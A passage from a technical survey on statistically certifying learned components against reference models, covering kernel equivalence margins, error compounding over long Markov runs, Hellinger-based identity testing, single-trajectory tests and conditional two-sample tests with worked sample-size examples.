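The test accepts if the observed KSD is below θ − γ₉₅, which equals θ′ + γ₈₀. If θ′ is zero, as in these experiments, it accepts when the observed KSD is below γ₈₀. This is the ordinary test of Q = P at a significance level of 20%, because the observed KSD of a perfect component is entirely sampling error. The 5% limit on false acceptance then affects only the margin stated on the certificate, not the decision. As the sample grows, that margin shrinks to zero and every imperfect component eventually fails.

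A margin chosen this way depends on how much data the user collected, not on how much error would be dangerous. It is about ten times as wide with 100 samples as with 10,000, yet a perfect component has at least an 80% chance of passing either test. The certificate is still valid if it includes θ, but someone has to decide whether θ is small enough. Liu and Gandy acknowledge that their margin needs a more intuitive interpretation, whereas drug regulators can use explicit biological criteria.

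For a safety claim, it makes more sense to fix θ first and use the power formula to choose the sample size. Suppose the intended use allows a distance of θ = 0.05 and the developer expects the component to be within θ′ = 0.01 of the reference model. The two sampling-error terms must then total at most 0.04. If they total 0.20 in a pilot run with 500 samples, they must shrink by a factor of five, which takes 25 times as many samples, or 12,500.

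Liu and Briol link the margin to a share of contamination instead. If a fraction ε₀ of the outputs comes from any other distribution and the rest from P, the KSD from P is at most ε₀√τ, where τ is the largest value of the down-weighted Stein kernel. Some contamination reaches this limit, so the margin suits a robust test, which has to tolerate all such contamination. An equivalence test cannot use the bound in reverse to conclude that the outputs come from P with a fraction ε₀ replaced, because many other distributions are also within that KSD of P.

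### What a kernel certificate covers

If a loss divided by some number B belongs to the kernel's family F, an MMD certificate with bound θ limits the shift in the average loss to at most Bθ. A user who can tolerate an increase of h in that average can set θ = h/B.

A certificate can also give an upper bound on the probability of some events. Suppose an output near 45°C would be dangerous, and the kernel is a Gaussian with a width of 2°C. The similarity of an output to 45°C is a function in F, and it is at least 0.88 for any output between 44°C and 46°C. If the reference almost never produces outputs near that range, a certificate with θ = 0.05 limits the component's probability of producing an output in the range to about 0.05/0.88, or 5.7%.

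A KSD certificate is harder to use. It covers functions of the form s_P·f + f′, where s_P is the gradient of log P and f belongs to F. To apply it to a particular loss, the user has to solve a differential equation for an f that makes this expression equal to the loss minus its mean under P, and then work out the size of f.

Neither certificate limits the TV distance. With any practical margin, the wind-direction component with ten crests would rightly pass an MMD test with the wider kernel, and the component that misses one of two distant peaks would rightly pass a KSD test. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, the distribution shifted by 1.7 has a TV distance of 0.96 from the reference, yet with γ = 0.5 the test returned "equivalent" 98% of the time. They chose that margin to study error rates, not as a recommendation, but the result shows that "equivalent" means little unless the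 kernel and margin are also given.

An MMD certificate can bound the TV distance between noisy versions of the outputs. A Gaussian kernel of width σ blurs both densities just as adding normal noise with standard deviation σ/√2 to the outputs would. If the outputs lie in a bounded range, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality converts a bound on the MMD into one on the TV distance between the noisy outputs. For wind directions and σ = 0.1 of a turn, the noise has a standard deviation of about 25 degrees, and the TV distance between the noisy outputs is at most the MMD. For an output made of ten such directions, the bound is about 500 times the MMD. Certifying a TV distance of 0.05 would require an MMD below 0.0001 and on the order of a billion samples.

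## A transition model used for many steps

A transition model usually runs many times, with each output becoming the next input. Suppose the reference is a table that gives a next-state distribution for each of 100 states, and a learned component will replace it in runs of 1,000 steps. The user wants the probability of any event in a run, such as ever entering a dangerous state, to change by at most 0.01. This requires a TV distance of at most 0.01 between the two distributions over whole runs.

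The user cannot treat whole runs as a finite list of outcomes. From a given starting state there are 100^1000 possible runs, so a test at the √K/ε² rate would take more than 10^1000 samples. The alternative is to test single steps and work out how their errors combine. (If the developer hands over the learned table, the user can compute every one-step distance directly. Samples are necessary when the component returns only next states.)

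### Replacing one step at a time

Imagine a series of hybrid runs. In hybrid k, the reference P makes the first k moves and the component Q makes the rest, so hybrid 1,000 is a pure reference run and hybrid 0 is a pure component run. Hybrids k and k − 1 differ only at move k:

1. Before move k, both follow P, so they have the same distribution over states.
2. At move k, one follows P and the other Q. From state x, this creates a distance of TV(P(·|x), Q(·|x)), which we average over the states that P reaches.
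3. After move k, both follow Q. This further processing cannot increase the distance.

By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two pure runs is at most the sum of these 1,000 differences:

TV(runs) ≤ Σ_k E[TV(P(·|x_k), Q(·|x_k))],

where x_k is the state of a reference run just before move k. In the Land of Oz, the average one-step distance was 0.04, so week-long forecasts from the two models differ by at most 7 × 0.04 = 0.28. The weights in the average depend only on the reference, so the user can compute them without running the component.

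The sum can exceed 1, the maximum possible TV distance. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, avoid this by tracking the overlap of the two distributions, which equals 1 − TV. If every one-step distance is at most ε, each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap, so after T steps the distance is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T. Their argument concerns the state at step T, but it also applies to whole runs.

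| One-step distance ε | Sum over 1,000 steps | 1 − (1 − ε)^1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.00995 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.99996 |

Lobel and Parr also give an example that reaches the bound exactly. The true system stays in one state forever, while the model leaves that state with probability ε at each step and never returns. For errors small enough for a certificate, the simple sum is therefore almost the best possible bound.

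### The simulation lemma

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act from rewards, a version of this result is called the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* to show that an agent can plan with a model estimated from experience. They show that with N states, T steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward per step is accurate to within ε if every transition probability is accurate to within a constant times (ε/(NT))².

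With 100 states, 1,000 steps and ε = 0.01, this requirement is 10⁻¹⁴, ignoring the constant. The replacement argument requires only a one-step TV distance of at most 10⁻⁵, which holds if every transition probability is accurate to within 2 × 10⁻⁷. Kearns and Singh needed only a polynomial bound, and theirs is looser because their proof uses relative errors. They separate out the runs that use any transition with probability below some cutoff β. On the other runs, an error of α in a transition probability is a relative error of at most α/β, which compounds over T steps. Balancing the errors from the two groups of runs gives β = √α, which is why the requirement contains a square.

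*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives a modern form of the bound that averages the one-step error over the states the true system visits, as the replacement argument does. It starts from an exact formula in which a one-step error matters only if it changes the expected future reward, so confusing two states that lead to equal rewards has no effect.

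Jiang describes the error as growing linearly with the number of steps, while *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as growing quadratically. The two descriptions are consistent because the largest possible total reward also grows with the number of steps. With a one-step distance of 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 steps, the error is at most about 1% of that total. The total is 1,000, so the absolute error can be about 10. Doubling the number of steps would double the percentage and quadruple the absolute error.

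In practice, learned models often go wrong much faster than this. According to Jiang, this is because many of them predict a single next state and train on its squared distance from the true one, which does not make the TV distance small. Such a model can output an image that is close to the right one in every pixel but impossible for the real system to produce. Its one-step TV distance is then 1, and the lemma gives no useful bound.

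If the model includes actions, the user has to test every combination of state and action, so with five actions, 100 tests become 500. An agent that uses the component to choose its actions also needs a larger allowance. Lobel and Parr show that the model's best policy can fall short of the true best policy by up to twice the error bound for a single policy.

### A budget for each step

The simplest way to stay within a total of 0.01 is to allow each of the 1,000 steps a TV distance of 10⁻⁵. At the identity-testing rate, this takes

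√100 / (10⁻⁵)² = 10¹¹

samples from each state, or 10¹³ in all, before constants. Doubling the length of the run halves the allowance and quadruples the cost.

This budget is stricter than necessary for some errors because it treats all errors of the same TV distance alike. The next table compares two errors that each have a one-step distance of 10⁻⁵. In the first, the component sometimes makes a transition that is impossible under the reference. In the second, each state has two equally likely successors under the reference, and the component gives one of them probability 0.50001.

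| Error | TV, one step | TV, 1,000 steps | Samples needed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible transition | 0.00001 | 0.00995 | about 10⁵ |
| Slight tilt | 0.00001 | 0.00025 | about 10¹⁰ |

The impossible transition uses almost the whole budget, but it is easy to detect because a single occurrence proves the error. The tilt does little harm over 1,000 steps for the same reason that it is hard to detect. Nearly all of the 10¹¹ samples are needed only to rule out tilts that would not matter.

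### Hellinger distance adds up more slowly

The Hellinger distance H treats the two errors differently. Its square can be written as

H²(P, Q) = 1 − Σ_y √(P(y)·Q(y)).

H² is 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the impossible transition and 5 × 10⁻¹¹ for the tilt, which is a hundred thousand times smaller. The sum Σ_y √(P(y)·Q(y)) measures how similar P and Q are, and equals 1 when they match.

Similarity is convenient for long runs because the probability of a run is a product of one-step probabilities, and so is its square root. Daskalakis, Dikkala and Gravin (2017), in *Testing Symmetric Markov Chains From a Single Trajectory*, use an exact formula for the similarity of two runs, which they credit to a 1978 paper by Kazakos. It multiplies T copies of a matrix whose entry for states i and j is √(P(j|i)·Q(j|i)). Row i of this matrix adds up to 1 − H²(P(·|i), Q(·|i)). If H² is at most h² in every row, each step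 therefore keeps at least a fraction 1 − h² of the similarity, and for two runs from the same starting state,

H²(runs) ≤ 1 − (1 − h²)^T ≤ T·h².

*Square Hellinger Subadditivity for Bayesian Networks and its Applications to Identity Testing* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2016) proves a more general inequality for networks of variables that depend on one another. For a run, the bound takes each pair of consecutive states, such as those at steps 7 and 8, and adds up the squared Hellinger distances between the two models' joint distributions for each pair. These distances also include any difference in which states the two models visit. The version above compares the models one row at a time, so it suits a test that starts from a chosen state.

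Daskalakis and Pan also considered the KL divergence, which adds up over steps too. But no number of samples can show that it is small, because an outcome too rare to appear in the data can make it arbitrarily large.

The TV distance is at most √2·H. To keep the TV between runs within 0.01, it is enough that H²(runs) ≤ 0.01²/2 = 5 × 10⁻⁵, which allows each state h² = 5 × 10⁻⁸. Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright prove that on the order of √K/h² samples are enough to reject any component whose squared Hellinger distance is at least h². This gives

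√100 / (5 × 10⁻⁸) = 2 × 10⁸

samples per state, 500 times fewer than with the TV budget. For a run of T steps the saving is a factor of T/2, because the cost now grows in proportion to T instead of T².

The test has two stages. The first draws on the order of 1/h² samples and rejects the component if too many land on outcomes that are impossible or extremely unlikely under the reference. In this example, the threshold is a share of about 10⁻⁸. A TV test can ignore such a small share, but even a small probability of impossible outcomes can produce a large Hellinger distance. The second stage computes a chi-square statistic, much like the one described earlier, on the remaining outcomes.

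The test accepts with high probability if the chi-square distance is at most h² at every state. A component meets this condition if each of its transition probabilities is within about 0.02% of the reference's. A developer who estimated each row by counting would need roughly 2 × 10⁹ training samples per state to get this close, about ten times the number the test needs, ignoring the test's constant factors. As with any chi-square limit, the component must also give zero probability to transitions that are impossible in the reference model.

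A user with fewer samples can certify shorter runs instead. With 2 million samples per state, the test can resolve h² down to about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is enough to certify only ten steps. Delgrange similarly proposes using the measured error of a learned world model to determine how far ahead an agent may plan. The survey reports that some reinforcement-learning methods already limit runs in the learned model to fewer than ten steps because errors compound.

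### Resetting to any state

The number of samples needed also depends on how the user obtains them. In the easiest case, the component is software that the user can start from any state as often as needed. The user then runs 100 separate tests with about 2 × 10⁸ samples each, or 2 × 10¹⁰ in all, and accepts the component only if it passes every test.

To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, each of the 100 tests needs a rate of at most 0.05%. With the majority-vote method, this correction requires about 2.5 times as many samples.

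False acceptance needs no such correction. A component that exceeds the limit at some state can pass only if the test at that state fails to detect the error. A 5% miss rate per test limits the overall rate of false acceptance to 5%, however many states there are.

### Receiving randomly drawn states

Sometimes the user cannot choose the state and instead receives random states, each paired with the component's next state. Levi, Ron and Rubinfeld introduced a theory of testing collections of distributions, such as the component's next-state distributions, one for each state. *A Survey on Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2020) has a section on this theory. Its problems include testing whether all the distributions in a collection are the same and whether they fall into a few clusters. Certifying a transition table is simpler, because the user already knows what each distribution should be.

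If all 100 states are equally likely, testing with random states takes about as many pairs as testing with resets. Among 2 × 10¹⁰ pairs, each state appears about 2 × 10⁸ times, with a standard deviation of only 14,000. If one state makes up only one pair in 10,000, the user must collect 100 times as many pairs to test it equally well.

The user can instead run one test on the pairs, which have 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible values. As with the weather table, the TV distance between the two distributions of pairs is the average of the one-step distances. The replacement argument requires only this average, provided that states appear among the pairs in the same proportions as in reference runs. Testing for an average of 10⁻⁵ takes √10,000/(10⁻⁵)² = 10¹² pairs, a tenth as many as 100 separate TV tests. But the result would not cover runs that start somewhere unusual and visit the states in different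 proportions.

### Watching one long run

The hardest case is a component that the user can only observe, such as a physical device that has been running for months. The user sees one long sequence of states and cannot restart the component. Consecutive states depend on each other, and the component may take a long time to reach some states.

Daskalakis, Dikkala and Gravin gave the first identity test for this setting. It covers symmetric chains, in which moving from i to j is always as likely as moving from j to i. In the long run, a connected symmetric chain visits all states equally often. They measure the distance between two chains as 1 − λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of square roots used above. Over a long run of T steps, the similarity of the two chains shrinks roughly like λ^T, so it takes about 1/(1 − λ) steps to tell two known chains apart.

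Their test needs a run of about n/(1 − λ) steps for n states, plus a term close to the reference's hitting time. The hitting time is the expected number of steps to get from one state to another, for the slowest pair of states. It only adds to the length of the run, whereas waiting between samples until the chain's state is nearly independent of its earlier states would multiply it. With 100 states and 1 − λ = 5 × 10⁻⁸, the main term, n/(1 − λ), is 2 × 10⁹ steps.

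A certificate based on this distance can miss differences that matter to a user. Daskalakis and colleagues describe two random walks on seven states, divided into a group of four and a group of three with no way to cross between them. The walks agree on the group of three but differ on the group of four. The distance between the walks is zero because a run that starts in the group of three never reaches the states where they differ. The certificate would not protect a user who later starts the component in the group of four.

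Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain*, use the largest one-step TV distance over all states instead. They do not require symmetry, but the reference must be ergodic, meaning that after some fixed number of steps it can be in any state, wherever it started. Their test works as follows:

1. Compute from the reference how often the run should visit each state.
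2. Reject the component if any state's count differs from the expected number by more than half.
3. For each state, collect the states that followed it and run an ordinary identity test on them.
4. Accept only if every state passes.

The successors of a given state are independent samples from its row of the table, because the next state depends only on the current one. However, in a run of fixed length, the number of visits to a state can depend on which successors were drawn. If a state can lead back to itself, a run with many visits to it probably had unusually many such returns. The analysis avoids this bias by choosing in advance how many successors to use and taking the first ones that appear.

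Up to logarithmic factors, the required length of the run is

(1/π*)·max{√K/ε², t_mix},

where π* is the long-run share of steps spent in the least-visited state and t_mix is the mixing time. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the distribution over states is within a TV distance of 1/4 of its long-run value, from any start. Both quantities belong to the reference, so the user can compute the length before observing the component. The component itself need not be ergodic, because one that gets stuck will fail the count.

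The number of steps needed depends on the least-visited state, because its test needs enough visits, and on the mixing time, because the counts need time to settle. For example, suppose the reference has two groups of 50 states and crosses between them about once in a million steps. A run of a million steps could spend nearly all its time in one group, and even a perfect component would then fail the count. With a mixing time of about 350,000 steps and each state taking up 1% of steps, the second term is 35 million steps, which is far smaller than the first term at the accuracy needed here.

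Wolfer and Kontorovich prove lower bounds of about √K/(π*ε²) and K·t_mix, so the first term is the best possible for the hardest references. They also show that a reference whose states have few successors can be tested with a shorter run. If each of the 100 states leads to four equally likely successors, √4 replaces √100 and the first term is one fifth as large.

The method cannot handle a reference model in which failure is permanent. Such a model eventually stays in the failed state forever, so every other state has a long-run share of zero. The user has to be able to restart the model after it fails.

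### A state visited once in 10,000 steps

Suppose the reference model spends one step in 10,000 in a rare state and divides the rest equally among the other 99 states. The table shows how long the run must be to test the rare state under each of three requirements, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The second row uses the Hellinger test from step 3, which works because the successors are independent.

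| Requirement at the rare state | Visits needed | Steps in the run | Time at a million steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV at most 10⁻⁵ | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁵ | 32 years |
| H² at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹² | 23 days |
| TV at most 0.01 | 10⁵ | 10⁹ | 17 minutes |

The third requirement is enough for this state because the runs in use rarely reach it. A 1,000-step reference run that starts from the long-run distribution visits the state 0.1 times on average. By the replacement argument, a one-step distance of 0.01 in this state adds at most 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the distance between runs.

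This leaves 0.009 of the total for the other 99 states, which the user can test with the Hellinger budget. Each of these states now has an allowance of h² = 0.009²/2,000, or about 4 × 10⁻⁸, and needs about 2.5 × 10⁸ visits. Each accounts for about 1% of steps, so a run of about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ steps is enough. That run takes about seven hours instead of 23 days.

The saving depends on where runs begin when the model is in use. If they all begin in the rare state, each visits it about 1.1 times, 11 times as often as before. The allowance for that state must then be 11 times smaller, so the test needs 121 times as many visits to it. The test run would have to last about 1.2 × 10¹¹ steps, or a day and a half.

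### Later single-run tests

Several later papers extend the test for symmetric chains. In *Testing Markov Chains without Hitting* (2019), Cherapanamjeri and Bartlett remove the test's dependence on hitting time. A reference with two almost separate groups of states can have a very large hitting time, even though one group may be enough to show that the component is wrong. They therefore look for sets of states that are well connected internally but nearly cut off from the rest, and test each set separately.

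*Identity testing of reversible Markov chains* (2021) extends single-run testing from symmetric chains to reversible ones, which in the long run move from state i to state j as often as from j to i but may visit some states more than others. It mentions applications of such tests to card shuffling and the spread of COVID-19. *A Geometric Reduction Approach for Identity Testing of Reversible Markov Chains* (2023) gives a simpler method that converts a reversible chain into a symmetric one and then applies Cherapanamjeri and Bartlett's test. The conversion is like splitting rain into "rain A" and "rain B" to make a weather distribution uniform.

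These methods are practical only for detecting large errors. Leaving out the hitting-time term, a symmetric chain with n states requires a run of about n/(1 − λ)⁴ steps, where 1 − λ is the distance to be detected. With 100 states, detecting a distance of 0.1 takes about a million steps, but detecting 5 × 10⁻⁸ would take more than 10³¹. For a reversible chain, n is replaced, up to a constant, by the reciprocal of the long-run share of steps spent in the least-visited state, so the state visited once in 10,000 steps would make the run about 100 times longer.

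## A component whose inputs are continuous

Suppose the component predicts tomorrow's temperature from today's air pressure. Pressure is a real number, so no value in a weather log occurs twice, and the user sees only one sample from each Q(·|x). The user therefore cannot test one input at a time, as they could with a table of 100 states. The problem is hardest when the user cannot run the reference or the component again and has only a log of inputs and outputs from each.

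### Why two logs are not enough

Lee, Cha and Kim (2026) prove in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that no test works for continuous inputs without further assumptions. The null hypothesis is that the two maps have the same output distribution at almost every input. If a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5% for all continuous distributions of inputs and outputs that satisfy this hypothesis, then its power is at most 5% against every alternative, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. This holds for any sample size, even when all inputs and outputs are known to lie in a bounded range.

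Testing is harder with continuous inputs than with a single input and continuous outputs. In the latter case, every test misses some bad components, but a shuffling test still detects many others.

The proof works by hiding the difference between the logs in the inputs. Suppose the reference's outputs are always near 10°C and the component's are always near 20°C. A third map returns a temperature near 10°C if the thirtieth decimal place of the pressure is even and near 20°C if it is odd. One log comes from running this map on pressures for which that digit is almost always even, and the other from pressures for which it is almost always odd. Both logs come from the same map, so the null hypothesis is true and a valid test rejects it at most 5% of the time. Yet apart from that one digit, the logs look just like the real ones from the reference and the component.

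For any fixed test, digits far enough along have almost no effect on how often it rejects. Even if a test checks the thirtieth decimal place, the digit that matters could be the thousandth. The test's rejection rate on the real logs is therefore as close as we like to its rate on some pair of logs from a single map, and that second rate is at most 5%.

He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, use the thirtieth decimal place to explain a theorem that Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. The theorem concerns conditional independence, which means that once we know one variable, a second gives no more information about a third. If we label each record with the log it came from, the two maps are equal exactly when the label is independent of the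 output given the input. The theorem does not apply directly, because it assumes random labels, while the lengths of the two logs are fixed. Lee and colleagues extend it to fixed lengths by showing that a random number of labels would stay close to its expected value.

They also describe two ways to proceed under stronger assumptions:

- The user can drop a few records at random, so that the labels behave as if they were random, and then run any test of conditional independence. With 1,000 records in each log, this might discard about 180 of the 2,000. The result is only as reliable as the assumptions of the chosen test.
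- The user can weight each record in the component's log by how much more common its input is in the reference's log, and then compare the two logs with an ordinary two-sample test. This requires an accurate estimate of the ratio of the two input densities, and the test becomes unstable where that ratio is very large.

*Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the density ratio by training a generator on each log and running it on the other log's inputs. The user therefore has to trust two more learned components to test the first, and the theory requires each generator's error to shrink faster than N^(−1/4).

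He and colleagues trace the frequent false alarms of a popular kernel test to this kind of error in the estimated output distributions. They also show that if the user knew the true distributions, a simple valid test would detect every alternative, given enough data.

### Running both maps on the same inputs

The hidden digit works only because the two logs can have different input distributions. A user who can run the reference can rule this out by feeding both maps inputs drawn from one distribution. As Gao and colleagues point out, the input–output pairs from the two maps then have the same distribution if and only if the maps agree at almost every input. The user can therefore run an ordinary two-sample test on the pairs, such as an MMD test. If both maps receive the same list of inputs, the user can set the threshold by swapping the two outputs at randomly chosen inputs, and the false-alarm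 guarantee holds for any sample size.

Only one of the maps has to be runnable, so if the reference exists only as a log, the user can run the component on the recorded inputs. Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2024), in *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors*, use this approach to check whether an image classifier's probabilities are accurate. They can easily draw labels from the classifier's stated probabilities, although they can't draw a second true label for a photograph.

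Their test estimates the squared MMD between the two output distributions at each input, averaged over the input distribution. Write p_i and q_i for the outputs of the reference and the component at input x_i. For each input, the test takes its nearest neighbors among the other inputs and averages

k(p_i, p_j) + k(q_i, q_j) − k(p_i, q_j) − k(p_j, q_i)

over these neighbors x_j. If the maps are equal, this expression has mean zero for any two inputs, however far apart, so the neighbors do not bias the test towards false alarms. Its power does depend on smoothness. If the component's outputs are too warm at one input and too cold at the next, the errors of neighbors cancel.

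The simplest version of the test compares the average with a normal distribution. The supporting theorem requires the number of neighbors to grow more slowly than N^(1/44), so it gives little guidance for one experiment, which used 100 neighbors and 2,500 inputs. A second version draws extra outputs from the reference at each input and substitutes them for the component's outputs to see how large the statistic gets by chance. It is valid at every sample size and needs only 20 extra outputs per input at the 5% level.

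In that experiment, the reference returned a synthetic redshift for a simulated galaxy image of 20 × 20 pixels. The component, a network trained on 20,000 examples, always output a mixture of two normal distributions. For some images the reference distribution had two broad peaks, but for the rest it had several narrow ones, which the network could not reproduce. The test rejected the network more often as the share of images with narrow peaks rose from one sixth to five sixths.

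Chatterjee and colleagues ran the test on the image classifier 100 times, using 1,000 test images each time. On birds and cats, the test rejected the original classifier every time. After they recalibrated the probabilities, it rejected 5–8% of the time. On cats and dogs, it rejected 13–17% of the time after recalibration, which suggests that some error remained.

### Two runs at the same input

Feeding both maps the same inputs prevents false alarms caused by hidden digits, but it does not prevent misses. Suppose the reference forecasts rain with probability ½ at every pressure, while the component forecasts rain exactly when the pressure's thirtieth decimal is even. The TV distance is ½ at every input, but with one output per input, the component's forecasts look like fair coin tosses to any test that does not check that digit. A network that derives its random seed from its input can behave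 similarly.

Running each map twice at the same input reveals the problem. The component always repeats its forecast, while the reference does so only half the time. In general, if p and p′ are two outputs of the reference at x, and q and q′ are two outputs of the component, then

k(p, p′) + k(q, q′) − k(p, q′) − k(p′, q)

is an unbiased estimate of the squared MMD at x. No neighbors are involved, so errors at nearby inputs cannot cancel.

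These estimates can also be used to certify a bound on the squared MMD averaged over inputs. For a kernel between 0 and 1, each estimate lies between −2 and 2, and estimates from different random inputs are independent. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average is at most the observed average plus 4.9/√N, with 95% confidence. With a million inputs, the margin is 0.005, so a user who observes an average below 0.005 can certify that the true average is below 0.01. This requires four million runs, two million of each map, but no assumption about how the output distributions vary with the input.

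### What an average leaves open

With continuous inputs, as with the weather table, the TV distance between the two distributions of pairs is the TV distance at each input, averaged over the input distribution. Each of the following components has an average TV distance of 0.01.

| Share of inputs with an error | TV distance at those inputs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 |

An average distance of at most 0.01 guarantees that no more than a tenth of inputs have a distance above 0.1. It also allows the component to be completely wrong on one input in a hundred.

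A user who can rerun both maps can certify the share of bad inputs directly. Suppose the output is one of 100 outcomes with known reference probabilities, and the distance bound is 0.05. The user draws 314 random inputs and runs a separate identity test at each, using a test that passes an input outside the bound at most 5% of the time. If more than 1% of inputs were outside the bound, each test would reject with probability at least 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, and all 314 would pass with probability at most 0.9905^314, which is just under 5%. So if all 314 pass, the user can state with 95% confidence that at most 1% of inputs lie outside the bound. Each test takes on the order of √100/0.05² = 4,000 samples, so the total is about 1.3 million, ignoring constant factors.

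Reducing the share from 1% to 0.01% takes 100 times as many inputs. No method based on random inputs can do much better, because it has to draw at least one input from the bad region. If a region has probability 10⁻⁴, the chance that 30,000 random inputs all miss it is 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. Even if the component is completely wrong throughout that region, the average distance rises by only 0.0001.

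If the user can name the region in advance, such as pressures below 950 hectopascals, they can draw inputs from that region and certify it separately. A few hundred inputs from there are more informative about it than millions drawn from ordinary days. This does not help with regions that nobody suspects.

The certificate also lapses when the input distribution changes. For example, suppose the component is completely wrong in storms, which make up 1% of the test inputs, and exact otherwise. Its average distance is 0.01. If someone uses it in a season when storms make up 20% of days, the average is 0.20. In general, if no region becomes more than c times as likely, the average distance grows by at most a factor of c, and here c = 20 gives exactly the increase observed. If the new inputs include a region that had probability zero in the test, no such factor exists. (Prompts to a language model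 raise the same problem.)

A user who knows the new input density can weight the old results by the ratio of the new density to the old. The resulting estimate is poor wherever the old test had few inputs. For example, in a region with probability 10⁻⁴ under the old density, 30,000 inputs give only about three results to weight. If the maps can still be run, drawing new inputs and repeating the test is better.

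Some distance measures dilute rare errors less than others. *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic, 2026) arranges the kernel measures in levels. Level 2 is the MMD between the distributions of input-output pairs, level 1 takes the squared MMD at each input and averages it over inputs, and level 0 does not weight inputs by their frequency. The differences are easiest to see with a finite list of inputs and an input kernel that treats different inputs as unrelated. Suppose the MMD is 0.5 at one input of probability 10⁻⁴ and zero at all others.

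| Level | Weight on the squared MMD at x | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | f(x) | 0.005 |
| 2 | f(x)² | 0.00005 |

Here f(x) is the probability of input x. Level 0 counts the rare error in full, but with continuous inputs that error has to be estimated from samples at other inputs. Moskvichev and colleagues therefore assume that the average of every smooth score of the output varies smoothly with the input.

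### Tests for particular inputs

A user who can run both maps and cares about one input can run them many times at that input. Local tests are for recorded data, or for drawing conclusions about many inputs at once, most of them untested. Such conclusions require an assumption about how the output distributions vary with the input. Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test*, illustrate this with a system that has two possible inputs and data only at the first. If the distributions at the two inputs can be chosen independently, the data provide no information about the second.

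The simplest local method compares outputs from inputs close to x. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *A Nonparametric Two-sample Conditional Distribution Test*, give more weight to records with inputs nearer x and compute the energy distance. Its square is twice the average distance between outputs from different sources, minus the average distances within each of the two sources. They assume that the joint density of inputs and outputs is twice differentiable in the input, with bounded second derivatives.

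In a wide window, the two sources may have inputs at different places, so even identical maps can produce different outputs. Narrowing the window reduces this effect but leaves fewer records. The usual best width for N records and d input coordinates is proportional to N^(−1/(d + 4)), which leaves on the order of N^(4/(d + 4)) records in the window. For N = 10,000, that is about 1,600 records with one coordinate, 100 with four and 14 with ten.

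Yan and Zhang also combine the local distances into one overall test. With four or more input coordinates, the bias from smoothing is too large to ignore at any smoothing width. The amount of computation grows as the fourth power of the sample size, compared with the square for an ordinary energy test. If the output distribution jumps at some pressure, the smoothness assumption fails, and a smoothing window that spans the jump can hide a real difference or create a false one.

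### Confidence bands over all inputs

Massiani and colleagues instead fit a smooth function to each data set and use a bound from learning theory on its error:

1. For each map, estimate how the average similarity of its outputs to any given output varies with the input. This is a regression whose result at each x represents the whole output distribution.
2. Compute an error band B(x) for each estimate, such that with high probability the true function lies inside the band at every input simultaneously.
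3. Report a difference at x if the distance between the two estimates exceeds the sum of their bands.

The result is a set of inputs where the maps differ. If each band fails with probability at most 2.5%, the probability of reporting any false difference is at most 5%. The records need not be independent, and one version of the bound remains valid as data arrive, even if earlier results determine later inputs.

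By the triangle inequality, the MMD at x is at most the distance between the estimates plus the same two bands. The user can therefore certify every input where this total is below the margin θ.

The guarantee assumes that the noise has light tails and that the true function belongs to the input kernel's family of smooth functions, with size at most a known number S. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, the band's width is a multiple of a term that is small near the data and approaches 1 far from it. Far from the data, each band is at least S wide. The limit on the function's size already keeps the difference within 2S, so the certificate adds nothing there.

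This assumption excludes narrow errors. With a Gaussian input kernel of width σ, a bell-shaped error whose own width is below about 0.7σ has infinite size, so no S bounds it. If σ is 10 hectopascals, a component that is wrong only within a band of 1 or 2 hectopascals violates the assumption. The fitted curve can miss the error, and the user would then certify inputs where the component is wrong. If no record falls inside the band, the user can't detect the error from the data.

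The first experiment compared two functions from 25 noisy measurements each. The theoretical bands were much wider than the bootstrap bands. The bootstrap also doesn't require choosing S, so Massiani and colleagues use it in practice. It kept the false-alarm rate at the intended level in their simulations with 100 points per data set, but it is a heuristic that the theorem does not cover.

The local approach was most useful when two functions differed only in a rarely sampled region. There it had more power than a method by Hu and Lei that combines all inputs into one statistic, even though that method was given the true densities. In another experiment, two noise distributions had the same mean but different shapes. A Gaussian kernel on the outputs detected the difference, while a linear kernel, which compares only means, did not. When only the means differed, the linear kernel had more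 power.

Massiani and colleagues also monitored a simulated linear system for changes in its dynamics. They compared 2,000 reference transitions with a sliding window of the latest 50. After a change at step 200, the test usually raised an alarm before the new dynamics had filled the window. When the state had more coordinates, the test detected only larger changes.

### A guarantee for every input

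If both maps can be run, a stronger smoothness assumption gives a TV bound for every input. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and changing the input changes each map's output distribution by at most L times as much in TV. If we divide the range into cells of width h and test both maps at each cell's center, every input is within h/2 of a tested point, so each map's output distribution differs by at most Lh/2 from its distribution at that point. By the triangle inequality, if the TV distance between the maps is at most 0.03 at every center, it is at most 0.03 + Lh everywhere.

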